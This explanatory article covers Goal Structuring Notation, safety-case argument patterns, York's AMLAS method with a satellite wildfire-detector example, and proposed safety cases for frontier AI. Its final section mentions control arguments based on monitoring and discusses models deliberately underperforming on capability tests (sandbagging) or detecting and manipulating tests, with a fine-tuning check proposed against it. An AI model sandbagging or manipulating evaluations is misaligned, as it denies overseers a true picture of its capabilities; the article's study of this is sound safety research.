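# Goal Structuring Notation and Safety-Case Argument Patterns for AI Systems

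## What a safety case is and how the notation sets one out

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a graphical notation for arguments. Engineers use it mainly for safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Such an argument about any property, such as security, is called an assurance case. In a GSN diagram, claims, evidence and background information have different shapes, and arrows show which claims and evidence the author takes to support each claim. Researchers at the University of York devised the notation in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, now maintains it as a free standard. Engineers first wrote safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, but researchers and developers have more recently begun to write them for AI systems,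 from single machine learning components to general-purpose models.

### Safety cases before GSN

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) writes that a safety case should present a clear, complete and defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular ...". He includes "acceptably" because absolute safety is out of reach, so whoever writes the case has to persuade someone that the system is safe enough by some standard of tolerable risk. The context matters because almost anything can be dangerous if used wrongly, and Kelly gives the example of a house-brick. Above all, a safety case needs an argument as well as evidence. Kelly remarks that an organisation can have a document titled "Safety Case" and still have no safety case, because nobody has written down a compelling argument.

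*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the UK nuclear industry in 1965, where it began in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. It was part of a change in regulation. Previously, a regulator wrote detailed rules and the operator showed that it had followed them. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets goals and the operator has to argue that its own design meets them. Other British industries adopted the practice after their own disasters: the railways after the King's Cross fire (1987) and the Clapham accident (1988), offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion (1988), and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire (2017).

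For decades engineers wrote these arguments in ordinary prose, often badly. In the cases Kelly reviewed, authors would supply hundreds of pages of failure analysis but barely explain how it related to the safety objectives. He reproduces a passage from a real industrial case in which two sentences refer the reader to numbered sections of two other documents, mention that operating limits "will need to be introduced" against a hazard while someone gathers more data, and leave it unclear whether the hazard is under control. In their 1995 paper *Safety Case Development*, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid describe having to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the argument, which often turned out to be convincing. Much of the reasoning was also known only to a few key people on the project. The three researchers worried about cost, and about flaws being introduced when someone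 later had to change a case whose structure nobody could see, though they did not think that most existing cases were flawed. These observations come from the York researchers' own experience of industry, not from a count of good and bad cases.

### From York to a community standard

The York group first tried to remedy this with a project named ASAM (A Safety Argument Manager), which applied the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work directly to industrial safety cases. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin separated a claim from the data offered for it and from the "warrant", the general reason why such data support such a claim. Industrial users found that they also needed a way to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the group combined Toulmin's ideas with goal-based requirements engineering, in which engineers break a broad goal into smaller ones. This history comes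 from the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, an account of the notation's impact on industry.

In the 1995 version of the notation, a goal was a requirement, target or constraint for the system to meet, whereas now it is a claim. Goals referred to "models" of the system, such as a plant schematic, and the notation had no separate element for context. Early industrial users drew their diagrams inconsistently because no one had published a settled definition. Kelly's thesis, *Arguing Safety*, supplied one, together with a step-by-step method for building an argument.

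Kelly's thesis dates from 1998, but the current standard, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), gives 1988 in its front matter and 1998 in its reference list. The earlier year is a misprint that also appears in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018). Kelly only joined York as a research student in 1994, and other authors date the thesis to September 1998. Citations that give 1999 probably take the year from the number of the York departmental report in which the thesis also appeared, YCST 99/05.

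Users from industry and universities agreed on the first version of the standard between 2007 and 2011 and issued it in November 2011. Version 2 (January 2018) made clarifications and small corrections. Version 3 (May 2021) made larger changes, reworking the rules for splitting an argument into modules and adding notation for recording confidence in parts of an argument and challenges to them. There appears to be no later version as of December 2026.

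It is harder to say how widely engineers use GSN. Staff at the University of York, which invented the notation, reported in about 2013 that 75% of all UK military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case. They got the figure from Adelard, a company that sells software for drawing such arguments. The figure is old and not independent, and it measures adoption rather than whether GSN made the aircraft safer.

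### Six shapes and two arrows

Core GSN has six elements. The examples in the table come from SCSC's standard.

| Element | Shape | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | "System X can tolerate single component failures" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How supporting goals bear on the goal above | "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | "Fault Tree for Hazard H1" |
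| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | A reference to background information, or a short statement of it | "All identified system hazards" |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author deliberately leaves without support | "All credible hazards have been identified" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a claim's wording or for the choice of a strategy | "Domain Standard 123 permits SIL apportionment approach" |

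(A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to a hazard. A SIL, or safety integrity level, is a grade of rigour that engineers assign to a safety function.)

Only goals contain the claims that make up the argument, and each goal must state a single claim in a complete sentence. A solution is a noun phrase that names a document or test result, and any claim about what it shows belongs in the goal above it.

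Two kinds of arrow join the shapes. A SupportedBy arrow has a solid head and runs from a goal to the goal, strategy or solution that supports it. It points down the page from the conclusion towards the evidence, which is the opposite of what readers used to flow charts may expect. An InContextOf arrow has a hollow head and usually runs sideways, from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. A small hollow diamond under a goal or strategy marks a line of argument that the author has not developed. Other symbols, for blanks and options, turn a diagram into a reusable pattern.

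Several rules determine what these drawings mean. The first is that no chain of arrows may lead back to the shape where it started, because a claim could then end up supporting itself. A shape may still have several parents and several children.

Supporting goals are jointly sufficient. If arrows run from goal G1 to G2 and G3, the author asserts that G2 and G3, if both are true, are enough to establish G1:

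(G2 and G3) → G1

The two arrows form a single inference, so the arrow to G2 can't be judged sound or unsound by itself. Placing a strategy between the goals doesn't change the logic. SCSC compares a strategy to the note "divide both sides by y" between two lines of algebra, and advises authors that they should be able to delete every strategy without breaking the argument. Safety arguments are generally inductive, so "enough to establish" means that true premises make the conclusion probable, not certain.

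Where two strategies stand under one goal, the goal needs both. Suppose G2 and G3 hang from one strategy and G4 and G5 from another. The author is then asserting

(G2 and G3 and G4 and G5) → G1

Core GSN has no symbol for two independent arguments, either of which would be enough if the other failed, though readers can easily misread a diagram like this one that way.

Context and assumptions apply to the element they are attached to and to the whole argument beneath it, so an author need not repeat them lower down, and nothing lower down may contradict them. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to, so an author who relies on it in two places has to link or state it twice. This difference matters to reviewers because a doubtful assumption near the top affects every goal below it, while a doubtful justification affects only one step.

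A diagram can obey all of these rules and still rest on a false claim. SCSC states that GSN only documents an argument that someone asserts, and that using the notation does not establish the argument's truth. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a page of guidance for defence projects, warns that the technique can give an unrealistic impression of rigour if people apply it poorly.

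### Building an argument in six steps

Kelly's method works from the top down, repeating the same steps at each level of detail. The standard illustrates it with a fictional automated press in a factory, the "CCC Whatford Plant".

The first step is to identify the goal. The author draws one rectangle at the top of the page and writes goal G1 in it, "Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant".

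**Step 2: define the basis of the goal.** The author looks for terms in G1 that a reader might not understand and attaches three contexts, which refer to the press design, the press's operation and the plant. The author deliberately gives "acceptably safe" no context because the rest of the argument will define it.

**Step 3: identify a strategy.** The author decides what would convince a reader that G1 is true and draws two strategies under it as parallelograms. S1 is to address all identified operating hazards, and S2 is to show compliance with all applicable safety standards and regulations. Under the rule about strategies, G1 needs both, so a press whose hazards are all under control but which breaks one of the regulations would not meet G1 as drawn.

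**Step 4 is to define the basis of the strategy.** Both strategies contain phrases that need a list to define them, so the author attaches the list of identified operating hazards to S1 as context C4 and the list of applicable standards and regulations to S2 as context C5. If the author expected readers to question the approach, they would add a justification here.

**Step 5 is to elaborate the strategy.** The author now writes one goal for each item on the lists. Under S1, the items are hazards: the plunger trapping an operator's hands (G2), the drive machinery trapping an operator's hands (G3), and the drive machinery trapping an operator's upper body (G4). In each case, the goal is that the press's designers have sufficiently mitigated the hazard. Under S2, the items are rulebooks: the UK regulations on work equipment (G5), the UK law enacting the European Machinery Directive (G6), and,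 for the press's programmable electronics, the international standard IEC 61508 (G7). The author then returns to step 1 for each new goal, one level down.

**Step 6: identify solutions.** Eventually a claim is simple enough for evidence to support it directly. The standard develops G3 until it reaches such a claim. G3 has two subgoals: that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts (G8), and that the press will halt safely if someone tampers with the cage (G9). A claim that the press's design provides adequate protection features supports G8, and an inspection report, drawn as a circle, supports that claim. G9 still needs more argument. Branches of a tree often end at different depths, and there is no correct number of levels.

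An author working down from the top claim may find that the evidence for the lowest claim does not exist or covers only part of it. If the author can't find better evidence, they have to weaken that claim until the evidence supports it, then check every higher goal that relied on it. They may have to weaken the top claim too. Authors can also work up from existing tests and analyses by asking what each one shows, though SCSC recommends this only to people with experience of GSN.

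### Two common mistakes

The press also illustrates what the standard calls a "leap of faith". Suppose the author had drawn a single arrow from G1, the claim that the press is acceptably safe, to G8, the claim about the cage. Both claims may be true, and the connection is obvious to the engineer who designed the cage, but a reader cannot see why a cage around some belts makes a whole press safe. The author can fix this by adding the missing steps, which are the strategy of addressing each hazard and then G3, the particular hazard that the cage is meant to control.

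The opposite fault is the "essay in the box", where the author writes a lengthy summary of the argument inside one shape, often with several claims in it. The diagram then no longer shows which evidence supports which claim. Even a short sentence can have this problem. "The design accommodates common-cause and common-mode faults" makes two claims, and a test report might support only one of them, so each needs its own rectangle. A goal with a second verb should often be split.

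### The trouble with context

Context is the element that most clearly distinguishes GSN from its main rival, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which has no context element and whose three elements correspond roughly to goals, strategies and solutions. It is also the hardest of GSN's six elements to define. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument* (Graydon, 2014) describes three ways to read an example from version 1 of the standard, in which a context labelled "Control System Definition" is attached to the goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate". The context could be a claim that the system in operation matches the definition, an indication of which system the goal is about, or a pointer to a document where readers can find details. The first reading adds a claim that somebody has to check, while the second adds nothing that could be true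 or false. The effect of the third is unpredictable because readers might look up anything in the document.

Reviewers who divide a review between them can miss hazards if they interpret context differently. In Graydon's example, reviewer A sees a hazard list attached as context, takes it as an explanation of the words "hazard list", and finds nothing to check. Reviewer B, working further down the same argument, takes the context as a claim that the list is complete and fit for use, and assumes that A has checked it. Neither reviewer checks the list, and the system goes into service with a serious hazard missing from it.

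Graydon proposes restricting context to explaining terms. Each context would take the form "X : Y", where Y explains what X means, and readers would judge the argument as if Y replaced X wherever it appears. This would prevent anyone from presenting a claim as context. In his reworked version of a published safety argument for an insulin pump, "Hazard log contains all credible hazards" becomes a goal, which needs evidence like any other. He concedes that authors would have to write longer text in some elements, and that there are too few published examples to be sure the restriction would suit everyone.

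Version 3 does not settle whether context explains a claim or makes one. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a set of slides listing the changes from version 2, includes no new definition of context, and the text of the standard still supports both readings. Contexts "define or constrain the scope" of a claim, which fits the reading as explanation, but a contextual statement also "makes an assertion in the argument structure", which fits the reading as a claim. Authors still may not use context for information that supports a claim's validity. They can now mark a context with an assurance claim point, which leads to a separate argument for trusting it. That argument can include the check that neither reviewer A nor reviewer B made. But the mark is optional, and it builds into the standard the use of context that Graydon found inconsistent with the definition.

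Authors can protect themselves by following his advice on this one point and stating completeness as a goal. One of the standard's examples puts "All relevant hazards are identified" in its own rectangle. The press argument has no such goal. Its strategy covers all *identified* hazards, and the list of them is a context. S1 should have a fourth goal under it, next to the three about trapped hands and bodies, stating that the list is complete.

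## Reusable argument patterns and York's method for machine learning components

The press argument divides a broad safety claim into one goal for each hazard. Many other safety cases do the same, so engineers will want to reuse the argument. An argument pattern is an argument with blanks to fill in and options to choose for a particular system. York researchers began writing patterns in the late 1990s and have since produced a set for machine learning components as part of a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems).

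### The danger of copying an argument

Engineers reused safety arguments before anyone documented patterns, usually by pasting text from an old safety case into a new one. Kelly and McDermid list six problems with this in *Safety Case Patterns*. The most dangerous is that the new system's context may differ from the old one's, so that an assumption the argument depends on is no longer true. Faults can also spread because nobody tracks where the text has been reused. The other four problems mostly cause waste: engineers overlook arguments they could have reused, managers can't plan around reuse, teams argue the same point in needlessly different ways, and nobody records what experienced authors know.

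One of Kelly and McDermid's patterns shows how reuse can drop an assumption. To support the claim that a system is safe, the pattern uses one goal for each safety-related function. Safe functions make a safe system only if they don't interfere with each other, so anyone using the pattern must also show either that the functions are independent or that their interactions are harmless. Suppose an engineer copies only the goals about functions from a vehicle whose brakes and steering have separate computers to one where they share a computer. Each goal may still be true, but together they no longer suffice to show that the vehicle is safe.

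Kelly and McDermid borrowed the idea of patterns from software designers, who had borrowed it from the architect Christopher Alexander. Alexander wrote down what makes a courtyard or a street pleasant to use, so that other architects could repeat it. Software designers added a fixed set of headings for recording why a design works and when to use it.

### Drawing and describing a pattern

In the GSN standard, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group defines four additions to the core notation.

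| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Solid ball on an arrow | Repeat the branch below. A label gives the number of copies; without one, there must be at least one copy. |
| Hollow ball on an arrow | Include the branch below or leave it out. |
| Solid diamond where an arrow divides | Choose among the branches. A label such as "1 of 3" says how many; without one, any number from one to all of them. |
| Curly brackets in the text, with a small triangle under the shape | A blank to fill in, such as {System X}. |

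The solid diamond is easy to confuse with the hollow diamond of core GSN, which marks an undeveloped line of argument. Before delivering a safety case, the author has to fill in every blank and settle every option. The only exception the standard allows is for very repetitive arguments, where the author may deliver a single template with the data that would fill it in.

A pattern also needs a written description, and three of the description's headings help prevent misuse. "Applicability" covers the circumstances in which the pattern works and the information an author needs before using it. "Consequences" lists the work that remains after the pattern has been applied. "Implementation" explains how to fill in the pattern and describes known pitfalls.

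Kelly's pattern for the ALARP principle, under which engineers reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", has all three. It applies only where people accept ALARP as a way to reason about risk. The author needs a list of hazards with their risk levels, and definitions of "intolerable", "tolerable" and "negligible" risk and of "disproportionate" expense. The goals left to support include the claim that reducing a given risk further would be disproportionately expensive. One pitfall is defining the three risk levels so that some hazards fall between them. Another is not agreeing when to stop reducing risks, so that engineers put very different amounts of effort into equal risks.

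Several pattern catalogues now exist. *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, by Hawkins and Kelly, collects patterns for software, and the *Assurance case patterns on line catalogue* offers 45 patterns for use in a tool called NOR-STA. *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, by Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, reports a trial of York's software patterns in two real-world case studies, run by the patterns' own developers.

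### The six stages of AMLAS

Established software assurance methods are poorly suited to machine learning. As Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, these methods assume that engineers break requirements down until they reach code, that people can understand the code, and that standard measures show whether tests have covered enough of it. None of these assumptions holds for a neural network, because developers train it on examples.

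AMLAS follows the way developers build machine learning components. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The table is based on a later account, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which revises the deployment stage.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
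|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | The safety requirements that fall to the component | G1.1: the component satisfies these requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's requirements; system and environment descriptions | Measurable requirements for the model; results of expert review or simulation | G2.3: the model's requirements are a valid translation of the component's |
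| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log; validation results | G3.1: the data is sufficient |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements; development data and internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | G4.1: the development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | The model and its requirements; verification data that the developers have not seen | Verification results; a justification of the verification data | G5.1, once per requirement: the model satisfies it |
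| 6. Deployment | The model; system and environment descriptions; the hardware specification | A log of assumptions; a check of the hardware and software; integration test results | G6.1: the component still satisfies its requirements inside the system |

Stage 1 defines what G1.1 means but produces no evidence of safety. The pattern includes an explicit assumption that the engineers of the wider system identified the right requirements.

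Under G1.1, a strategy splits the argument into development and deployment. The development half requires both G2.2, the goal that the model meets its requirements, and G2.3. Below G2.2, a solid ball indicates that G5.1 is repeated for each requirement. The data and learning arguments attach to G2.2's contexts at assurance claim points, as separate confidence arguments, so the direct support for G2.2 comes from verification.

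A safety-case author can support G5.1 with testing, mathematical proof or both. Paterson and colleagues note that proof methods can't yet handle the size of many networks used in industry. A proof may also concern tiny changes to pixels, from which an engineer can infer little about how the network will perform in rain.

### A satellite that looks for wildfires

Researchers at York and engineers at Craft Prospect, a Glasgow company, applied AMLAS to a wildfire detector for a group of eight small satellites intended to monitor Oregon. On each satellite, a neural network marks the burning pixels in an image, and the satellite sends a text alert with the fire's location and the time. An alert takes about 5 kilobytes and a full image about 20 megabytes, so alerts can go to the ground first. Hawkins and colleagues identified two hazards: the emergency services could miss a fire or respond to a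 false one. They wrote four system requirements to control these hazards.

| System requirement | Requirement for the model |
|---|---|
| Locate an active fire within 200 m | MLSR1: mark only points less than 6 pixels (180 m) outside the fire's real boundary |
| Inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None, because this depends on how often satellites pass and how fast they communicate |
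| Identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures | MLSR2: detect 95% of real fires that meet the Schroeder conditions, an accepted threshold for labelling fire in satellite data |
| Raise false alarms no more often than the existing service, which averages 52 a month | MLSR3: make no more than 52 false detections a month |

A further requirement, MLSR4, is that the model perform this well across a list of land types, fire sizes, cloud levels, times of day and seasons.

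The translation has two weak points, both relevant to G2.3. The system requirement covers every active fire that the instrument captures, but MLSR2 leaves out faint fires, and the conditions listed for MLSR4 exclude night-time and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres. A fire that has just started may well be small and faint. The safety case needs an argument that missing such fires is acceptable, and the stated rationale, that the existing service misses 5% of fires, doesn't provide one.

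The other weak point is the figure of 52. NASA's fire service, FIRMS, detects about 5,000 fires a month across the United States, and about 52 of those detections are false. The team used this national count as the limit for Oregon alone, which is generous for one state. As a proportion, the limit would be about 1% of detections.

For the data stage, the team wrote ten requirements on the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The development images came from the Landsat-8 satellite and showed South America in 2018. Automatic rules had produced the labels, and nobody had corrected them by hand. The team noted that the rules might label intense heat in cities as fire. They compared labels with images by eye, found a small amount of error and accepted it as normal for a large data set.

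In the learning stage, the first network missed large areas of fire, so the team retrained it on smaller image tiles. On 1,000 internal test tiles, the new model raised no false alarms and missed fire in eight. It therefore missed fire in 0.8% of tiles, which Hawkins and colleagues report as detecting 99.2% of fires. If some tiles contained no fire, as the data requirements imply, the model missed more than 0.8% of fires.

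### When verification fails

People from another organisation collected the verification images, which came from New Zealand, North Dakota, Tokyo, southern New England and the Canadian prairies. They did not tell the developers which images contained fires. The component failed on every urban image, producing many false detections. It also failed on one other image because the area it marked did not line up with the real fire, and the team could not explain the mismatch.

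When a test fails, machine learning developers usually can't look for a faulty line of code as other programmers can, so under AMLAS they return to an earlier stage. For the wildfire failure, that could be either of two stages.

The team chose to record that the model is unsuitable for urban areas, which amounts to revising the requirements. They have to remove "urban" from the list in MLSR4 and exclude cities from the context of G1.1. Whoever writes the safety case for the whole system then has to find another way to detect fires in cities, or show that none is needed.

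The developers could instead return to the data. The mislabelled city heat is an obvious possible cause of the false detections, though the team did not test this. The developers would correct the urban labels, add urban images without fires, retrain the model and repeat the internal tests. The verification team would then need new urban images. In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues insist on hiding verification data from developers, because a developer who knows the images can produce a model that passes on them but fails on similar ones.

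### Testing in a simulated orbit

The detector had not flown when the team published its safety case, so the deployment evidence comes from a simulator connected to real hardware. The University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)* also describes this set-up. The team fed the simulator real Landsat-8 images of Oregon. They had hoped to check the detections against FIRMS, but the two sets of images were taken too far apart in time. They inspected the detections by eye instead, and counted errors under three rules because some pixels were ambiguous.

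The model made 921 detections. The most generous rule gave no errors, the middle rule gave 4 missed fires and 27 false alarms, and the strictest gave 7 missed fires and 96 false alarms. The model comfortably met the 95% requirement under all three. Hawkins and colleagues write that it "marginally missed" the limit on false alarms under the strictest rule, but 96 is nearly twice the limit of 52. They also compared errors from one satellite pass with a limit for a whole month. Even under the middle rule, about 3% of detections were false, compared with about 1% for FIRMS.

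### Filling in one branch

The branch for MLSR2 runs from the top claim down to the verification results. With the blanks filled in and the wording simplified, it reads:

- G1.1: The wildfire detection component satisfies its safety requirements over Oregon.
  - G2.1: The model satisfies those requirements as developed.
    - G2.2: The model meets MLSR1 to MLSR4.
      - G2.4: The model meets its performance requirements, MLSR1 to MLSR3.
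        - G5.1: The model detects at least 95% of real fires that meet the Schroeder conditions.
          - G5.2: The verification was independent of the development. *Evidence: the record that another organisation collected the images.*
          - G5.3: The model meets MLSR2 on the verification images.
            - G5.5: The test results show this. *Evidence: the verification results.*
            - G5.6: The test computer is similar enough to the satellite's. *Undeveloped.*
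            - G5.9: The images are sufficient to test MLSR2 for use over Oregon. *Evidence: the justification for choosing them.*

The author chose testing alone, so the argument omits the goals about mathematical proof. G5.6 keeps its hollow diamond because AMLAS contains no pattern for it. G5.9 is the hardest to support because it depends on both how many fires the images contain and which ones.

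### How many test fires are enough?

AMLAS sets no sample size. The following calculation is the present author's own, not York's. If a model detects exactly 95% of fires, its chance of detecting *n* independent fires in a row is 0.95^n:

0.95^58 ≈ 0.051  
0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

A model that is no better than 95% therefore has less than a 5% chance of detecting 59 fires out of 59. A developer who sees such a result can claim "at least 95% detected" with 95% confidence. If the plan allows one miss, the developer needs 93 fires:

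0.95^93 + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95^92 ≈ 0.050

The developer has to choose between these plans before testing. Testing 59 fires and adding 34 more if the model misses one would raise the chance of accepting a model that detects only 95% of fires from 5% to about 7.5%.

The wildfire team's verification set was probably too small for this claim. Its five land types, two fire sizes and three cloud levels give 30 combinations that contain a fire. With one image for each, even a perfect score would support only a claim of "at least 90%". Several fires in the same image would add little, because they share the same cloud, sunlight and sensor and so are not independent.

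The formula assumes that the test fires are a random sample of those the satellite will encounter, and adding more test fires does not correct for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a model detects 99% of fires under clear skies and 60% under heavy cloud, and that a fifth of the fires it encounters in use are under heavy cloud. Its real detection rate is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 91%. If all 59 test fires are under clear skies, the model still has a 55% chance of detecting every one.

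AMLAS verification data is not a random sample either. Paterson and colleagues expect it to contain too many difficult cases, because its purpose is to find failures. A developer who wants to claim 95% in use therefore needs a second, representative sample or must weight each kind of fire by how often it occurs. MLSR4 further raises the number of fires needed, because showing 95% separately for each of the five land types takes at least 5 × 59 = 295.

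*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), by a different team, emphasizes this kind of reasoning more, including how to divide a system's numerical safety target among its components.

### Other applications, and the limits of the method

Paterson and colleagues report several other uses of AMLAS, including one on the "AI Clinician", a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. Scoping and requirements were the hardest stages there, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as an unsafe treatment. Borg and colleagues, who built a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, also stressed context and requirements, and the need to repeat stages.

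The third case is a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Deployment revealed that the model could classify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard the designers had missed. The team had to revisit the hazard analysis on which stage 1 depends. This is why the 2025 deployment pattern includes a goal about monitoring the component throughout its life.

Paterson and colleagues leave open how to set precise metrics for the model's requirements, how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds, and how to check that requirements and evidence remain valid in use. Their worked example illustrates the first problem. A car's camera system must detect stop signs in 95% of frames, among other requirements, and they translate these into a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A detector that found only 90% of signs and never raised a false alarm could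 reach that score and still miss too many signs.

Independent evidence about AMLAS is scarce. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, York's page promoting the method, calls it "peer-reviewed and validated", but the customer it quotes is a co-author of the wildfire paper. Paterson and colleagues say more cautiously that existing studies give some evidence of applicability and that their own evaluation continues. They welcome Borg's study as an independent and critical test, but don't report any specific criticism from it.

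AMLAS covers only the machine learning component, so the rest of the system needs another method, such as York's BIG argument. It also deals mainly with offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before putting it into use. The AI Clinician learned from rewards, through reinforcement learning, and Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS needs further work for such systems. They also say that generative models, such as large language models, are not their main concern. The wildfire team could write MLSR2 because the detector has one task and each image has a right answer. A general-purpose model has many tasks, and its developer does not have a complete list of the settings in which people will use it.

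## Building a safety argument for a frontier AI model

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. Because their uses are so open-ended, anyone writing a safety case first has to choose what to argue about. One option is to argue that the finished model, at release, is not capable enough to cause some serious harm, with tests as the main evidence. The other is to identify a system's hazards, or the ways it could cause harm, throughout its life and argue that decisions made during design, training, release and use keep each one under control. AI safety researchers have mostly taken the first approach since 2024, while safety engineers at York argue for the second.

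### The proposals of 2024

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- **Inability:** the AI system cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** it cannot cause one while restrictions such as monitoring are in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended.
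- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge it to be safe.

They expected developers to move down this list as models became more capable. Their cases cover a fixed period of use, called a "deployment window", during which the chance of catastrophe should stay below a threshold such as 0.1%. They drew their cases in GSN and suggested that authors could attach a probability to each shape.

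Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, also expected early cases to rely on inability arguments, but not for long, because models would eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. They use "argument" as GSN does, for the whole hierarchy of claims, whereas in CAE it means the reason that links one claim to what supports it. Their sketch of a safety case has a numerical objective, which is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million.

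### From total risk to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) developed a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Some of them worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). They chose CAE because its diagrams are simpler than GSN's. They also avoided numerical risk thresholds because, in their view, nobody could yet reliably connect test results to one.

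Each claim in the table rests on the claim in the row below it, together with the side-claim in the right-hand column.

| Claim, simplified | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable risk | The list of risk areas is complete, and the risks are acceptable in total |
| C1.1: It poses no unacceptable cyber risk | C2.x: "Conventional" and "novel" attacks together cover all attacks |
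| C2.1: It poses no unacceptable risk of conventional attacks | C3.x: The developer has chosen the right risk models |
| C3.1: It cannot raise a technical non-expert to a higher tier of attacker against critical national infrastructure | C4.x: The proxy tasks and pass marks are adequate |
| C4.1 and C4.2: It stays below the pass mark at finding and at exploiting weaknesses | C6.x: The developer has chosen the right ways to run the tests |
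| C6.1: It stays below the pass mark in one way of running them | C7.x: The testers drew out the model's full ability |
| C7.1: The test score is below the pass mark | |

A risk model here combines an attacker, a method and a target. The technical non-expert in C3.1 might be a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The next tier up is a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. A full case would have a separate claim for each risk model.

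A proxy task is a measurable task that stands in for the real attack. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of characters. Testers can run the model on these automatically, help it when it gets stuck, or give volunteers the model and measure how much better they do with it. The automated tests matter because an attacker with some technical skill might build an agent that is more capable than the attacker using the model directly.

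### The claims that carry the weight

Only C7.1 is a measurement. In the notation used earlier for GSN's supporting goals, the steps up from it are:

(C7.1 and C7.x) → C6.1  
(C6.1 to C6.n and C6.x) → C4.1  
(C4.1 and C4.2 and C4.x) → C3.1  
(C3.1 to C3.n and C3.x) → C2.1

A low score therefore says little about national infrastructure unless the side-claims hold, and each of them is open to serious doubt.

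For C3.x, Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest risk models, because a model that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This assumes that models acquire skills in roughly the order people find them difficult, but a model could be of little use to a beginner and still save an expert weeks of work. The template also counts "uplift" only when an attacker moves up a tier, so a model that let an apprentice attack a hundred times as many targets would provide none. Goemans and colleagues leave this gap to later research.

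C4.x requires the exercises to resemble real attacks and the pass marks to separate one tier of attacker from the next. To set the pass marks, developers need to know how non-experts and apprentices perform without the model, but volunteers in an experiment may be less determined than criminals. A developer under commercial pressure also has a reason to pick tasks its model does badly on.

C7.x can fail in two ways. Testers may not try hard enough with prompts, tools and further training, or may lack something the attacker has, such as a government's private database of software flaws. The model may also deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Goemans and colleagues propose checking for this by fine-tuning the model on correct solutions, since a sandbagging model would find it hard to keep failing after that, though poor examples could leave an ability hidden. In 2024 they thought existing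 models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. Anthropic declines to guarantee in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it will keep meeting its criteria for misaligned AI, because AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of each of C3.x, C4.x, C6.x and C7.x, and the four doubts are independent:

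0.9^4 ≈ 0.66

The reviewer can be only 66% sure that all four hold, even if nobody disputes the test score. If one is false, the model might still be safe, but the argument would no longer establish that it is.

The template leaves some side-claims as assumptions. One of these, C2.x, does not follow from the definitions Goemans and colleagues give, although they call it logically true because conventional and novel attacks are opposites. They define a conventional attack as one that uses well-understood and currently observed techniques, and a novel attack as one that uses currently unknown methods. A technique that researchers have published but no attacker has yet used fits neither definition. Defining a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional would close this gap.

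### The York critique

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that arguments of this kind treat a system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at release. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design. Testing is one of many steps that make an aircraft safe.

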